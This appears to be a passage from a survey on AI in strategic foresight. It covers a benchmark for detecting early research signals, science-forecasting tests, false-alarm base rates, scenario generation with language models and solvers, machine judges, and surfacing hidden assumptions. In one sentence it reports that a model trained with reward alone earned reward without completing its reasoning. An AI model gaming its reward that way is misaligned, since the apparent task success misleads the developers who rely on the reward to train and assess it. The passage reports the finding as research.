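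The researchers collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. A language model extracted up to two research directions from each abstract published by 2023, and software merged those with nearly the same meaning. This produced 133,426 candidate problems and methods. For each year, the researchers calculated each candidate's share of the papers on its topic. For 2024, they counted papers that cited the candidate's early papers, because research directions often change names as they grow. Each candidate then had to pass four tests.

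| Test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Growth | An exponential curve fitted to the yearly shares slopes upward from a starting year to 2023 |
| Later rise | The 2024 share is at least 1.2 times the highest share from 2019 to 2023 |
| Persistence | For a problem, the 2023 share is at least 80% of its peak since the starting year. For a method, the share never falls by more than 20% in a year, ignoring falls from years with only one paper |
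| Early faintness | Before the starting year, the share was never above its starting-year level or 60% of its 2023 level, whichever is higher |

Only 125 candidates passed. Two of the researchers reviewed them and kept 66, which belong to 18 of the 25 topics.

One of the 66 is retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they answer. Their share of papers on large language models started small and rose every year. As a multiple of the 2023 share, it was 0.03 in 2019, 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021 and 0.45 in 2022. In 2024 it reached 2.95, well above the required 1.2.

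In the test, a system receives the name of a mature topic and must list at least ten early problems or methods, using only evidence from before the end of 2023. For systems that search, software removes later papers. Models that answer from memory are only told to respect the cutoff, which *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found unreliable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judges whether each prediction names the same research direction as one of the validated signals. For instance, GPT-5.4 got credit for "retrieval-augmented generation".

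The main score, F1, combines precision P, the share of predictions that are correct, with recall R, the share of signals found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a list has four validated signals, and a model makes twelve predictions, two of which match different signals. Then precision is 1/6, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.25. The researchers also report coverage, the share of signals found in a model's first ten predictions. Wrong predictions reduce coverage only if they push correct ones out of the first ten.

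| System | How it works | F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Memory only | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | Reads 50 retrieved papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Searches in several steps | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Memory only | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Searches in several steps | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Memory only | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reads 50 retrieved papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |

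Human judges scored the systems similarly, from 5% to 9%. Zhou and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Many of the errors were close to a correct answer. On trustworthy AI, GPT-5.4 predicted work on making a model's confidence accurate, while the validated signals included helping users trust a system to the right degree. On attention mechanisms, which let a model focus on parts of an image, it listed small design variations, while the reference contained whole families of designs. On models trained to fill in hidden words, it predicted only variations on that training and missed the idea's spread to video. On large language models, it found two of the five validated problems but ranked them only tenth and eleventh.

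More searching helped up to a point. Tongyi DeepResearch covered 6.6% of signals with no searches, 16.6% with three rounds, 18.2% with eight and 10.4% with no limit. The final drop may be partly chance, because coverage is an average over 30 short lists and a drop of eight points is equivalent to missing every signal on two or three more lists.

### What the low scores mean

The instructions make a high F1 impossible, so a score of 10.1% is better than it sounds. Sixteen of the 30 lists contain only one validated signal. A model that makes ten predictions and finds that signal has a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 18%. If a model made exactly ten predictions for every list and matched every signal once, its average F1 would be about 33%. Coverage has no such limit, so the best system's coverage of 18.5% is clearer evidence of poor performance.

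Some predictions that the judge marked wrong may also have been good ones. Two people who could not see the validated signals reviewed 100 unmatched predictions, and one found 57% of them plausible and the other 49%. The validated list leaves out some important directions. "LLM factuality" passed all four tests, but the reviewers removed it because of the shape of its yearly counts. GPT-5.4 received no credit for its second prediction for problems with large language models, "hallucination and factual unreliability".

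Looser matching would not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues tried software that measures similarity of wording, all seven systems scored between 80% and 88%. The software also rated "program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning" as closer to retrieval-augmented language models than "retrieval-augmented generation" was.

In other ways the test is too easy. The models are told which topic matured, whereas a planner in 2019 would not have known to look for the origins of large language models. The cutoff also comes too late for the signal to be weak, since by the end of 2023 the share of papers on retrieval-augmented models was already about 33 times its 2019 level. The test also excludes the faintest signals. One direction was left out because it had only one paper in 2023, too few to show growth before the cutoff, although 18 papers cited it in 2024.

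The most puzzling result is that the models scored so poorly even though their training data runs past 2023. Zhou and colleagues argue that any memory of later events would raise the scores, so the models' true foresight must be even weaker. But if models fail even when they may know what happened, they may be failing at something other than foresight, such as guessing which directions the researchers' procedure would keep and how broadly it would name them. Testing models trained only on text from before 2024 would help determine whether the low scores reflect weak foresight.

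The systems also never answered that a topic had no early signals. Seven of the 25 topics had none that passed, but every system listed 3 to 13 problems or methods each time it was asked about one of these topics. These false alarms do not affect F1, because the researchers calculated it only for lists with at least one signal.

### Forecasting scientific advances

BackTrend covers a single field. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested forecasts in eight fields with CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The model has to predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, choose which of four methods will achieve it, describe how it would achieve the advance itself, and estimate when the advance will appear.

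GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79% of the time for advances made after its training cutoff, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that worked. The six models tested each answered between 45% and 53% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have gotten 57% right.

As with BackTrend, memory did not help much. GPT-5.4 correctly answered only about half of the yes-or-no questions about advances from before its cutoff. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the questions themselves, since many of those with the answer "no" are slightly altered versions of real findings, and a model can easily miss the change.

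All the models tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are too conservative about timing, but the choice of events also contributes to these errors, because the test can include only advances that have already happened. Suppose several advances each have an even chance of arriving in 2025 or 2030. A sensible forecaster might predict 2027 for all of them, but a test run before 2030 can include only those that arrived in 2025, so every prediction it scores will be too late.

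Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after many of the advances had been published. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the results.

Wu and colleagues say CUSP tests forecasts of particular events rather than broader foresight. Each question describes the advance, so the model does not have to detect it. Still, the gap between models' performance at choosing a method and at proposing one suggests a scanner in which simple software could list every topic with a faint signal and the model could rank them.

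### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if few faint topics grow. Suppose 1% of them do, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Of 10,000 faint topics, 100 will grow, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 that won't. Only 80 of its 1,070 alerts, about 7%, are right.

In BackTrend, 66 of 133,426 candidates became validated signals, or about one in 2,000. The same detector would catch about 53 of them and raise more than 13,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 250 would be right. A practical scanner would do better because it could easily discard the many candidates that appear in only one year, but any given alert would still probably be wrong.

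Human scanners have the same problem. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated an early-warning system for new health technologies. The system caught 71% of the important technologies (its sensitivity) and correctly passed over 73% of the others (its specificity). Only 14% of the technologies it flagged were important, which implies that about 6% of all the technologies were important.

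Conservation experts seem to have done much better. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 emerging issues that a 2009 scan had identified. Five, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. But the reviewers were partly judging their own scan, and reviewing only the issues it identified cannot show how many important ones it missed.

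Waiting for a second sign reduces false alarms, but it also misses some real signals and delays alerts. If the detector checks each flagged topic again and makes its errors independently, it will flag 64 of the 100 growing topics and 99 of the others both times, so about 39% of the remaining alerts will be right. In practice, the errors often won't be independent, because several news reports may repeat the same mistaken source.

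Alerts that are right 7% of the time can still be useful. If checking each one takes an analyst a day, checking is worthwhile on average when a true early warning is worth more than about 14 days of the analyst's time. A company that rebuilt its strategy after every alert would need a much higher share of them to be right.

### Training on signals that faded

A model could learn to scan for weak signals by training on past examples that researchers reconstruct. The training set must also include signals that looked promising and then faded, because a model trained only on signals that led to something important would learn to treat every odd fact as important.

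To build such a set, researchers could choose many past dates, list every topic that was still faint on each date by applying a rule to earlier documents only, and record which topics grew over the following years. During training, the model would read an archive that stops at the chosen date and state the probability that each topic will grow. Its reward would be based on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. This would train the model to rank candidate topics. To train it to find them as well, developers could have it search the archive and propose its own, then reward each correct alert and penalize each false one.

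A training set with the natural mix would contain very few growing topics, so developers might use equal numbers of growing and fading ones. The model's probabilities would then be far too high for real use, and developers would have to correct them. Suppose a model trained on an even mix gives a topic an 80% chance of growing, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of faint topics really grow, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the corrected odds are 4 to 99, or about 4%. Testing on an even mix is just as misleading, because 89% of the alerts from the detector in the earlier example would be right.

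It can be hard to decide what counts as fading. BackTrend's best example is contrastive pretraining, a way of training image models without labelled pictures. In one of the 25 topics, which covers an older type of image model, the number of papers on it grew from 1 in 2019 to 65 in 2023, then fell to 7 in 2024. A forecaster in 2021 would have been right to predict growth by 2023 and wrong to predict it by 2024. Researchers were still using the method, but they had moved it to a newer type of model that this topic's paper count didn't capture. Training labels should therefore cover several later dates and follow an idea across fields.

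Researchers have tried parts of this design. The supply-disruption forecaster learned from real outcomes to estimate the chance of a rare event, but only for one kind of event, one month ahead. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) comes closest to using reconstructed precursors. In it, a model identifies the earlier papers that most directly inspired a later one, then writes out how they could have led to it. Each example starts from a paper that was eventually written, so this method alone cannot show the model ideas that led nowhere.

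*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will perform better, so its data include less successful ideas. When trained with reward alone, the model earned reward without completing its reasoning, so the researchers first trained it on a small set of worked examples. Comparing pairs teaches a model to rank ideas, but not to predict that neither will succeed, which is usually the right answer when scanning for weak signals.

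None of these experiments trained a model to search an archive for weak signals and graded it on both the signals that grew and those that faded. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026), also untested, proposes that AI systems model how experts notice, interpret and check signals over time. Records of that process could supply examples of signals that experts considered and rejected, which published papers rarely mention.

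BackTrend's 66 signals are too few to train on, and they all come from one field over six years. Its other candidates could provide many examples of signals that faded, but developers would need archives covering more fields and decades to find enough signals that grew.

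## Generating scenarios and judging a set of them

Planners who have found a weak signal still have to work out where it could lead. They usually do this in a workshop, by writing three to five scenarios and preparing for all of them. Language models can now write such a set in seconds, but judging its quality is much harder.

### Five criteria for a set

Practitioners commonly use five criteria to judge a set of scenarios. For Polyscene, a program published in October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues took these criteria from the scenario-planning literature and turned each one into rules that a computer can check. The rules refer to drivers, which are the uncertainties that distinguish one future from another.

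| Criterion | What practitioners mean | What Polyscene checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It could happen, even if it is unlikely | Each action serves its actor's goals, answers another actor or prepares a later step that does, and the events form one connected story |
| Internally consistent | Its parts do not contradict each other | No moment in the story breaks a stated rule, such as "only a united cartel can keep up an embargo" |
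| Relevant | It tells the organisation something about its decision | Something on the organisation's list of concerns ends up changed |
| Challenging | It disputes what the organisation expects | At least one driver ends differently from the expected outcome |
| Different from the others | It is more than a variation on one basic story | No two scenarios end with the same combination of drivers |

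A computer can check consistency and difference well once an analyst has written the rules and chosen the drivers. Its checks for relevance and challenge are cruder. They count a scenario as relevant if it makes even a small change to a listed concern, and as challenging if it has an unexpected ending, even one that every manager has already thought of.

Plausibility is the hardest to check, because the computer has only the goals and actions that the analyst wrote down. An implausible scenario can also be worth writing, as Shell's "three miracles" scenario showed.

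### Drafting scenarios with a language model

The simplest method is to give a model a topic, a date and a few drivers, and ask for several scenarios. *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2023) examined the usefulness of ChatGPT's scenarios. By mid-2025 the practice was common. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in which 63% used AI to develop scenarios. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) tried an early version in which people did the analysis and a model turned their notes into stories. OPSI called the result "fast-food foresight" and warned that the quality might be lower.

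More elaborate systems give different roles to several copies of a model. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) proposes a team of agents that each specialise in one field. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini to imitate a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants ask what would follow from a change and then what would follow from that. They gave each copy a one-word attitude to AI, ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, and had it work through three rounds of consequences. Without the attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were harmful.

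The researchers ran this method 30 times on each of four uses of AI, including a toy that answers children's science questions and a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. After about 20 runs, few new risks or benefits appeared, and the mix of topics hardly varied from run to run.

Changing the model did not help much. Like GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 generated many social consequences and almost no environmental ones. Two specialists who reviewed the list for the toy pointed out that widespread sales would add to electronic waste.

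### Sameness across models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured sameness on a much larger scale. Parikh asked 105 language models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and ran each prompt eight times. The models named oak in 95% of answers about trees and hammer in 95% of answers about tools. When they could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

People's answers vary much more than models' answers do. Parikh compared the models with US undergraduates from around 2004 on 14 categories, counting one vote per model. The most popular answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The models' votes were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. Asking several models for scenarios may therefore add much less variety than asking several people.

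Asking for something unusual did not solve the problem. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers. Planners who ask for a surprising scenario may likewise all get the same one.

Unlike a one-word answer, a scenario depends on a long prompt and can vary in many more places. But the shared blind spot that Fröhling and colleagues found suggests that longer answers can have the same problem.

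Parikh also traced how sameness developed during the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. Before its developers taught it to answer questions, 23% of its answers matched the most common answer across the 105 models. Training on example answers raised this to 54%, and the later stages, including reward training, raised it only to 57%. Ordinary reward training thus neither caused most of the sameness in this model nor removed it.

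### Searching a formal model

Polyscene generates scenarios with a solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying logical rules, rather than a language model. An analyst describes the actors, what they want, what each can do, and when each action is possible. The solver then looks for chains of events that meet the criteria without exceeding a maximum number of events. It returns one chain for every distinct outcome it can reach.

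An earlier IBM system favoured chains of likely events. Polyscene does not rank scenarios, so familiar futures have no advantage in the search.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on conflicts between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The model has 65 types of action, from public statements to fighting. News data from the last week of 2020 determined whether each pair of countries started out neutral, tense, hostile or at war. No pair was at war on 1 January 2021. In this model, a hostile pair goes to war when one side masses its forces and then strikes, while for other pairs a threat must come first.

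Each of the 15 drivers is whether a particular pair is at war at the end, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. With a budget of five events, the solver could reach eight of these combinations.

| Pairs at war at the end | How the scenario gets there | Wars that happened by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–US | Iran masses forces and strikes | Iran–US |
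| Iran–Ukraine | Iran strikes Ukraine, then masses forces against the US | None |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–US | Iran strikes Ukraine, and the US strikes Iran | Iran–US |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–US | Iran strikes Israel, and the US strikes Iran | Both |
| Russia–US | Sanctions and a threat lead to a US strike | None |
| Iran–US and Russia–US | Russia threatens the US, which strikes both countries | Iran–US |
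| Russia–Ukraine | Demands and a threat lead to a Russian attack | Russia–Ukraine |

Three of the five pairs that fight in at least one scenario did go to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States fought in June 2025. None of the ten pairs that stay at peace in all eight scenarios went to war.

### Why the conflict case is a weak test

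All three wars came from the seven pairs that began as hostile or tense in the starting data. The search only narrowed those seven to five, by dropping Russia–Israel and China–US. Five pairs drawn at random from the seven would include all three wars about 29% of the time, compared with about 2% for five drawn from all 15.

The researchers also knew what had happened by the time they published the model, so hindsight could have influenced their choice of countries and rules. They set the thresholds for tense and hostile relations using news from 2020, which reduces but does not remove this risk. They defined war differently at the start and the end. A pair started at war only if the data recorded at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week, but when the researchers checked the outcomes, they counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison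 as an illustration of the method, not as a separate test.

Some of the stories are odd even when their endings are right. In the steps leading to the Russian attack, Ukraine asks Iran for help, although the starting data listed Iran as hostile to Ukraine. The rules allow this, but an expert on the region would probably object.

Whether the set covered the real outcome also depends on the date you check. On 1 January 2026, of the three wars, only the one between Russia and Ukraine was under way, as in the last scenario. From 22 to 24 June 2025, all three were under way, but no scenario has all three. A budget of seven events produces 11 outcomes, and none of those has all three either.

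Polyscene is also limited to what its analyst has modelled. In a second case study, on shipping, the model had no action for moving cargo across Panama by rail, which the shipping company Maersk did during the 2024 drought. A language model might well have suggested it. A natural next step would be to use a language model to propose actors and actions and a solver to search the combinations, but Abdelwahed and colleagues did not try this.

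### Human and machine ratings

Training a model to write scenarios requires a fast way to grade them, and the obvious choice is to use another model. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings with people's. GPT-4o mini wrote 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents do or assist with particular tasks at work. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job on a scale from 1 to 5, and Gemini 3 Flash rated all 8,356 on the same scale.

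| Quality | Workers' average | Machine judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The judge rated the scenarios as more plausible and much less original than the workers did. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the judge recognised patterns from its training data. If so, both ratings of originality may be fair, since a risk that appears in many documents can still be new to a nurse or an accountant. The workers' rating is more useful for planning because a scenario has to challenge its readers.

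The judge's plausibility scores would make a poor training reward. Since the scores are whole numbers, an average of 4.81 means that at least 81% of the scenarios got the top score of 5. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the GRPO algorithm gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

A second judge would not necessarily help. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o re-rate 370 scenarios. The two judges rarely gave the same score for plausibility, but 98.9% of the time both scores were positive, both neutral or both negative. That agreement means little when nearly all the scores are positive. Models' scores may also be similar because the models share the same biases. When Fröhling and colleagues had three models sort consequences into risks and benefits, the models' labels matched more closely than those of three people.

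Machine judges can also exaggerate differences between models. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. Human experts gave Claude Fable 5 an average of 4.14 and Mistral Large 3.04, while a machine judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. The order was the same, but the gap grew from 1.1 points to 1.8.

A stronger test of quality would be to show planners scenarios written by models and by experts without telling them which are which. Such blinded comparisons are rare. *IdeaTaste* (2026) makes one for research ideas, using equal numbers of model proposals and human papers.

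The closest comparison in foresight is by Fröhling and colleagues, but their raters judged individual risks rather than whole scenarios. Experts who did not know where each risk came from judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. For risks that people identified without AI, the figure was mostly between 12% and 43%. People identified fewer risks, but raters generally considered those risks more likely.

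This result favours the models less than it seems. The people were recruited from an online platform and worked alone, unlike experienced foresight teams. One group of experts rated the models' risks and another rated the people's, so some of the difference could come from one group being stricter. Seven senior specialists also reviewed the models' risks for three of the uses and added 19 more, including the risk that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the report would never reach a school or the police.

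Researchers can also judge generated material by what people do with it. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), six teams started from model-generated risks and five from risks that AI practitioners had suggested. The teams that started from the model's risks identified more indirect consequences. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because the study had only 11 teams.

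### Scoring coverage

Once the outcome is known, researchers can score a set of scenarios on coverage, which is whether one of them matches what happened. As in the 1913 test, they must fix the number of scenarios in advance, and they must also fix the level of detail. Workshops often combine two yes-or-no drivers to make four scenarios. Those four cover every possible outcome at that level of detail, so the set scores perfectly whatever happens. Five such drivers make 32 combinations, and four scenarios can cover only four of them.

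Vague wording has the same effect as leaving out drivers. Take a European factory whose parts arrive through the Suez Canal. Three drivers matter to it: whether the canal closes, whether ships divert, and whether the factory stops production. They allow eight combinations. Consider two scenarios:

- "Disruption to Red Sea trade puts manufacturers under pressure."
- "The canal stays open, ships divert around Africa, and the factory stops because parts arrive late."

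In late January 2024, after attacks on ships, several European factories were in the second situation. A lenient grader would give both scenarios credit, although only the second gives the factory a reason to keep more parts in stock. The first scenario would also fit every other combination except the one where nothing happens, six in all.

One remedy is to subtract the share of combinations that a set covers:

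score = (1 if the outcome is covered, otherwise 0) − share of combinations covered.

The vague scenario then scores 1 − 7/8 = 0.125 and the precise one 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If nothing had happened, they would have scored −0.875 and −0.125. The four-scenario set built from two drivers always scores zero. Since some combinations are much more likely than others, a better version would subtract the probability that a simple baseline forecast assigns to the covered combinations.

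Polyscene's Suez scenarios show why the date must also be fixed. One ends with the canal open, ships diverted and the factory running, which matched events in mid-December 2023. By late January, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin had halted European plants, and no scenario in the set includes a halt. The matching scenario also gets the cause wrong, because its ships divert around a blocked canal that the authorities later clear. The real blockage of March 2021 lasted a week, while the diversion caused by the attacks was still going on two years later. A planner who prepared for a short blockage would have been badly prepared for the long diversion, so scoring only the final state can miss an important difference.

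### Unlikely scenarios that are worth having

If coverage is the only goal, the best strategy is to write up the most probable outcomes, but this leaves out unlikely ones that would do great damage. The figures below are invented for the same factory and assume there is room for three scenarios. Nothing happens in the remaining 40% of cases.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss avoided by preparing | Probability × loss |
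|---|---|---|---|
| Ships divert, factory runs | 30% | €2 million | €0.6 million |
| Canal closes, factory runs | 15% | €3 million | €0.45 million |
| Canal closes, ships divert, factory runs | 10% | €4 million | €0.4 million |
| Ships divert, factory stops | 4% | €50 million | €2 million |
| Canal closes, ships divert, factory stops | 1% | €80 million | €0.8 million |

Choosing the three most probable outcomes gives 55% coverage and saves an average of €1.45 million. If the two outcomes in which the factory stops replace the second and third, coverage falls to 35% but the average saving rises to €3.4 million.

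Adding a probability to each scenario and using the Brier score does not solve this. The score doesn't penalise a model for honestly giving the stoppage a 4% chance, but it also gives the model no reason to use one of its three places on a stoppage instead of a harmless event. The measure of coverage therefore needs to weight each outcome by how much preparation would help. The organisation should set these weights before it sees the scenarios, because a model that set its own could give high weights to whatever outcomes it had covered.

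Scenarios can also change what happens. Pérez-Ortiz warns that forecasts may help cause the events they predict. A good scenario may instead prompt people to prevent the disaster it describes, and then it counts as a miss. Backtests avoid both problems because nobody at the time could have read the scenarios.

### A possible training design

These scores could be used to train a model on whole sets of scenarios. The design below is untested. It combines outcome rewards, which have worked for short-range point forecasts, with rule checks like Polyscene's.

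As in the training design for weak signals, the model would read archives that each stop at a different past date. For each date, developers would choose a decision somebody faced, such as how many parts to keep in stock. Using only the archive, they would pick about five yes-or-no drivers and set the value of preparing for each outcome. The model would then write four scenarios, each with a chain of events and a final yes or no for every driver.

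A checker would then discard duplicates and any scenario that breaks a rule, for instance by having ships pass through a closed canal. Another model would read each story without its driver values and try to infer them. If its values differed from the writer's, the story would be too vague or wrongly labelled, and the checker would discard it. Every discarded scenario would still use up one of the four places, so the writer could not make up for a contradiction with better coverage.

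If the real outcome matched a remaining scenario, the reward would be the value of having prepared for it. Otherwise the reward would be zero. The expected reward for a set S is

Σ p(x)w(x), summed over the outcomes x in S,

where p(x) is the probability of an outcome and w(x) is the value of preparing for it. This is the last column of the table above, so the model would have a reason to include the factory stoppage. GRPO could then compare several sets written for the same decision.

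With more drivers, exact matches become too rare to learn from. Ten drivers give 1,024 combinations, and four scenarios cover only 0.4% of them. Developers could give partial credit by counting the drivers on which the closest scenario is wrong. This also rewards sets whose scenarios differ from each other. Suppose there are five drivers and all 32 combinations are equally likely. If a set has two scenarios that differ on only one driver, the closer one is wrong on an average of two drivers. If the two scenarios are opposites, the average falls to about 1.6. But a model could get this better score by writing one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario about every topic, so developers would need to check that the trained model does better than that fixed pair.

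A separate bonus for unusual scenarios might counter the sameness that Parikh measured, and Parikh notes that training methods designed to preserve diversity already exist. But answers can be unusual because they are wrong. Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers of the 105 models, but in a sample of 22 of its answers that no other model had given, only 15 were valid. One invalid answer was "barometer" as a type of weather. Any bonus should therefore apply only to scenarios that pass the checks.

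Rare outcomes would make learning slow, because an outcome with a 4% chance happens only about once in 25 independent cases. The horizons would also be as short as those in the experiments on point forecasts.

The trained model should also have to beat a simpler system. A program could take a good point forecaster's probabilities for every combination, multiply them by the same weights and choose the four highest. If that list did as well as the trained model's on new cases, training on scenarios would have improved the stories but not the choice of futures. Planners could then compare the trained model's scenarios with an expert team's, without knowing who wrote which, to test whether the stories are useful.

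## Finding hidden assumptions and grading the reasoning

A scenario can challenge what managers expect only if somebody knows what they expect. People seldom write down what they take for granted, so planners have developed ways to uncover these assumptions. Researchers have begun to test whether models can help, and whether a judge can grade reasoning well enough to train a model on the grades.

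### How planners expose assumptions

In assumption-based planning, planners take a finished plan and ask what must be true for each step to work, much as Shell's team did with the three miracles. They pick out the assumptions that could fail during the life of the plan and would badly damage it if they did. For each one, they prepare a response and choose a signpost, an event that would warn them of the failure.

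Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check, in which they list the premises behind a judgment and ask why they believe each one and what would make it untrue. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. Team members find it easier to criticize the plan when everyone has agreed to treat it as a failure.

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe how two companies looked for their hidden assumptions with some help from language models. They use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that a company takes for granted in its strategy. Unum Limited, a British employee benefits insurer, looked for its ghost scenario in early 2025. Its strategy team reviewed strategy documents, board minutes and company announcements, and drew on a survey of executives.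 Most executives expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI.

The strategy director chose two assumptions from the resulting list to challenge, and senior management approved them. One concerned whether AI would mainly replace workers or create skilled jobs, and the other how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Both matter to the company because it insures employees and its products work alongside state healthcare and benefits.

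People found these assumptions, and the models helped challenge them. Unum prompted a model to act as an expert scenario planner, argue for and against an assumption, and link to its sources, which the team then read. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposite versions of each assumption and worked out how either could come true by 2040. The Finnish food company Fazer began with 15 assumptions, gathered from interviews with senior managers, and narrowed them to three or four. Ramirez and Lang wrote the article with two co-authors who worked at the companies. It does not test whether a model could have found the assumptions or whether the strategies improved.

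### How much an assumption matters

Planners with 15 assumptions and time for three need a way to choose. A simple measure of an assumption's cost is

cost = P(false) × (chance of success if true − chance of success if false).

Suppose a plan has a 0.7 chance of success if an assumption is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false, and the assumption has a 0.3 chance of being false. The plan's real chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. Managers who never question the assumption believe the chance is 0.7, so they overestimate it by 0.15. This is the chance that the assumption is false times the resulting drop in the chance of success, or 0.3 × 0.5. Another assumption might be twice as likely to be false but, if false, lower the chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.6. It would lead to an overestimate of 0.06, so managers could check it later.

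The effects of several assumptions on a plan's expected chance of success do not simply add up. Suppose there are two assumptions like the first, and the plan's chance of success is 0.2 whether one or both fail. If they fail independently, at least one fails 51% of the time, and the expected chance of success drops by 0.255, rather than by the 0.30 you would get from adding their separate effects. If they always fail together, it drops by only 0.15.

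An assumption also isn't necessarily worth checking just because the plan would suffer badly if it were false. If Unum could discover in time that the first assumption was false and switch to a plan with a 0.5 chance of success, checking would raise its overall chance of success from 0.55 to 0.64. If it had no better plan to switch to, checking wouldn't improve its chance at all.

### Asking a model what its forecast depends on

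A model's own forecasts rest on assumptions too, and the easiest way to find them is to ask the model. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. It defines a crux as a question that a model answers differently across repeated forecasts of the same event, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each and 15 Metaculus events about 30 times each.

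The researchers made two lists of cruxes for every event, one by asking a model in advance where the forecasts would disagree and the other by having a model compare the finished forecasts in pairs. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted disagreement about free throws. The finished forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which anyone could look up.

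Software grouped the basketball cruxes by meaning, and only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. If the two lists had been random samples from one pool, the figure would have been 39.2%. This shows that the model predicted a different kind of crux from the ones that arose, which is not quite the same as doing worse than guessing at random. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came closer to the random-sample figure, at 18.8% against 25.1%. The models in the main runs were small, and larger ones may be better at predicting their own cruxes.

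Running a model several times and comparing the answers therefore reveals more than asking it once, but it cannot reveal an assumption that every run shares. Shell's managers all expected to keep drilling and ordering tankers, so comparing their forecasts would have shown no disagreement on the point that mattered most. Planners should expect the same problem with models, since their answers are often similar.

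Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, however little it matters. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a prediction market's price moves when a crux resolves. The price should move only if the crux's answer was in doubt and the outcome depends on it. These are the two factors in the cost measure. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits (a unit of information), compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the resolution time at random.

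In the earlier example, learning whether the assumption was true would move the plan's chance of success from 0.55 to either 0.7 or 0.2. By the standard formula, that is worth about 0.16 bits, ten times the best model's score. The answers to the models' cruxes hardly moved the market, although traders may have anticipated some of them before they became official.

### Finding what documents leave out

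Software engineers face a narrower version of the problem. A requirement such as "the system shall respond quickly" rests on an unstated assumption about how fast is fast enough. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything unstated that a competent engineer must take as true to build it correctly. Its system finds vague wording, has a language model spell out the assumption behind it, and asks an analyst to confirm or correct the result.

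On a collection of 312 requirements with 847 marked assumptions, the system scored an F1 of 0.79 (precision 0.81, recall 0.78). That is far above the scores for weak signals, but the system could use vague words such as "quickly" to locate assumptions. A plan to order ten tankers by 1975 assumes that there will be oil to carry, but it contains no vague words.

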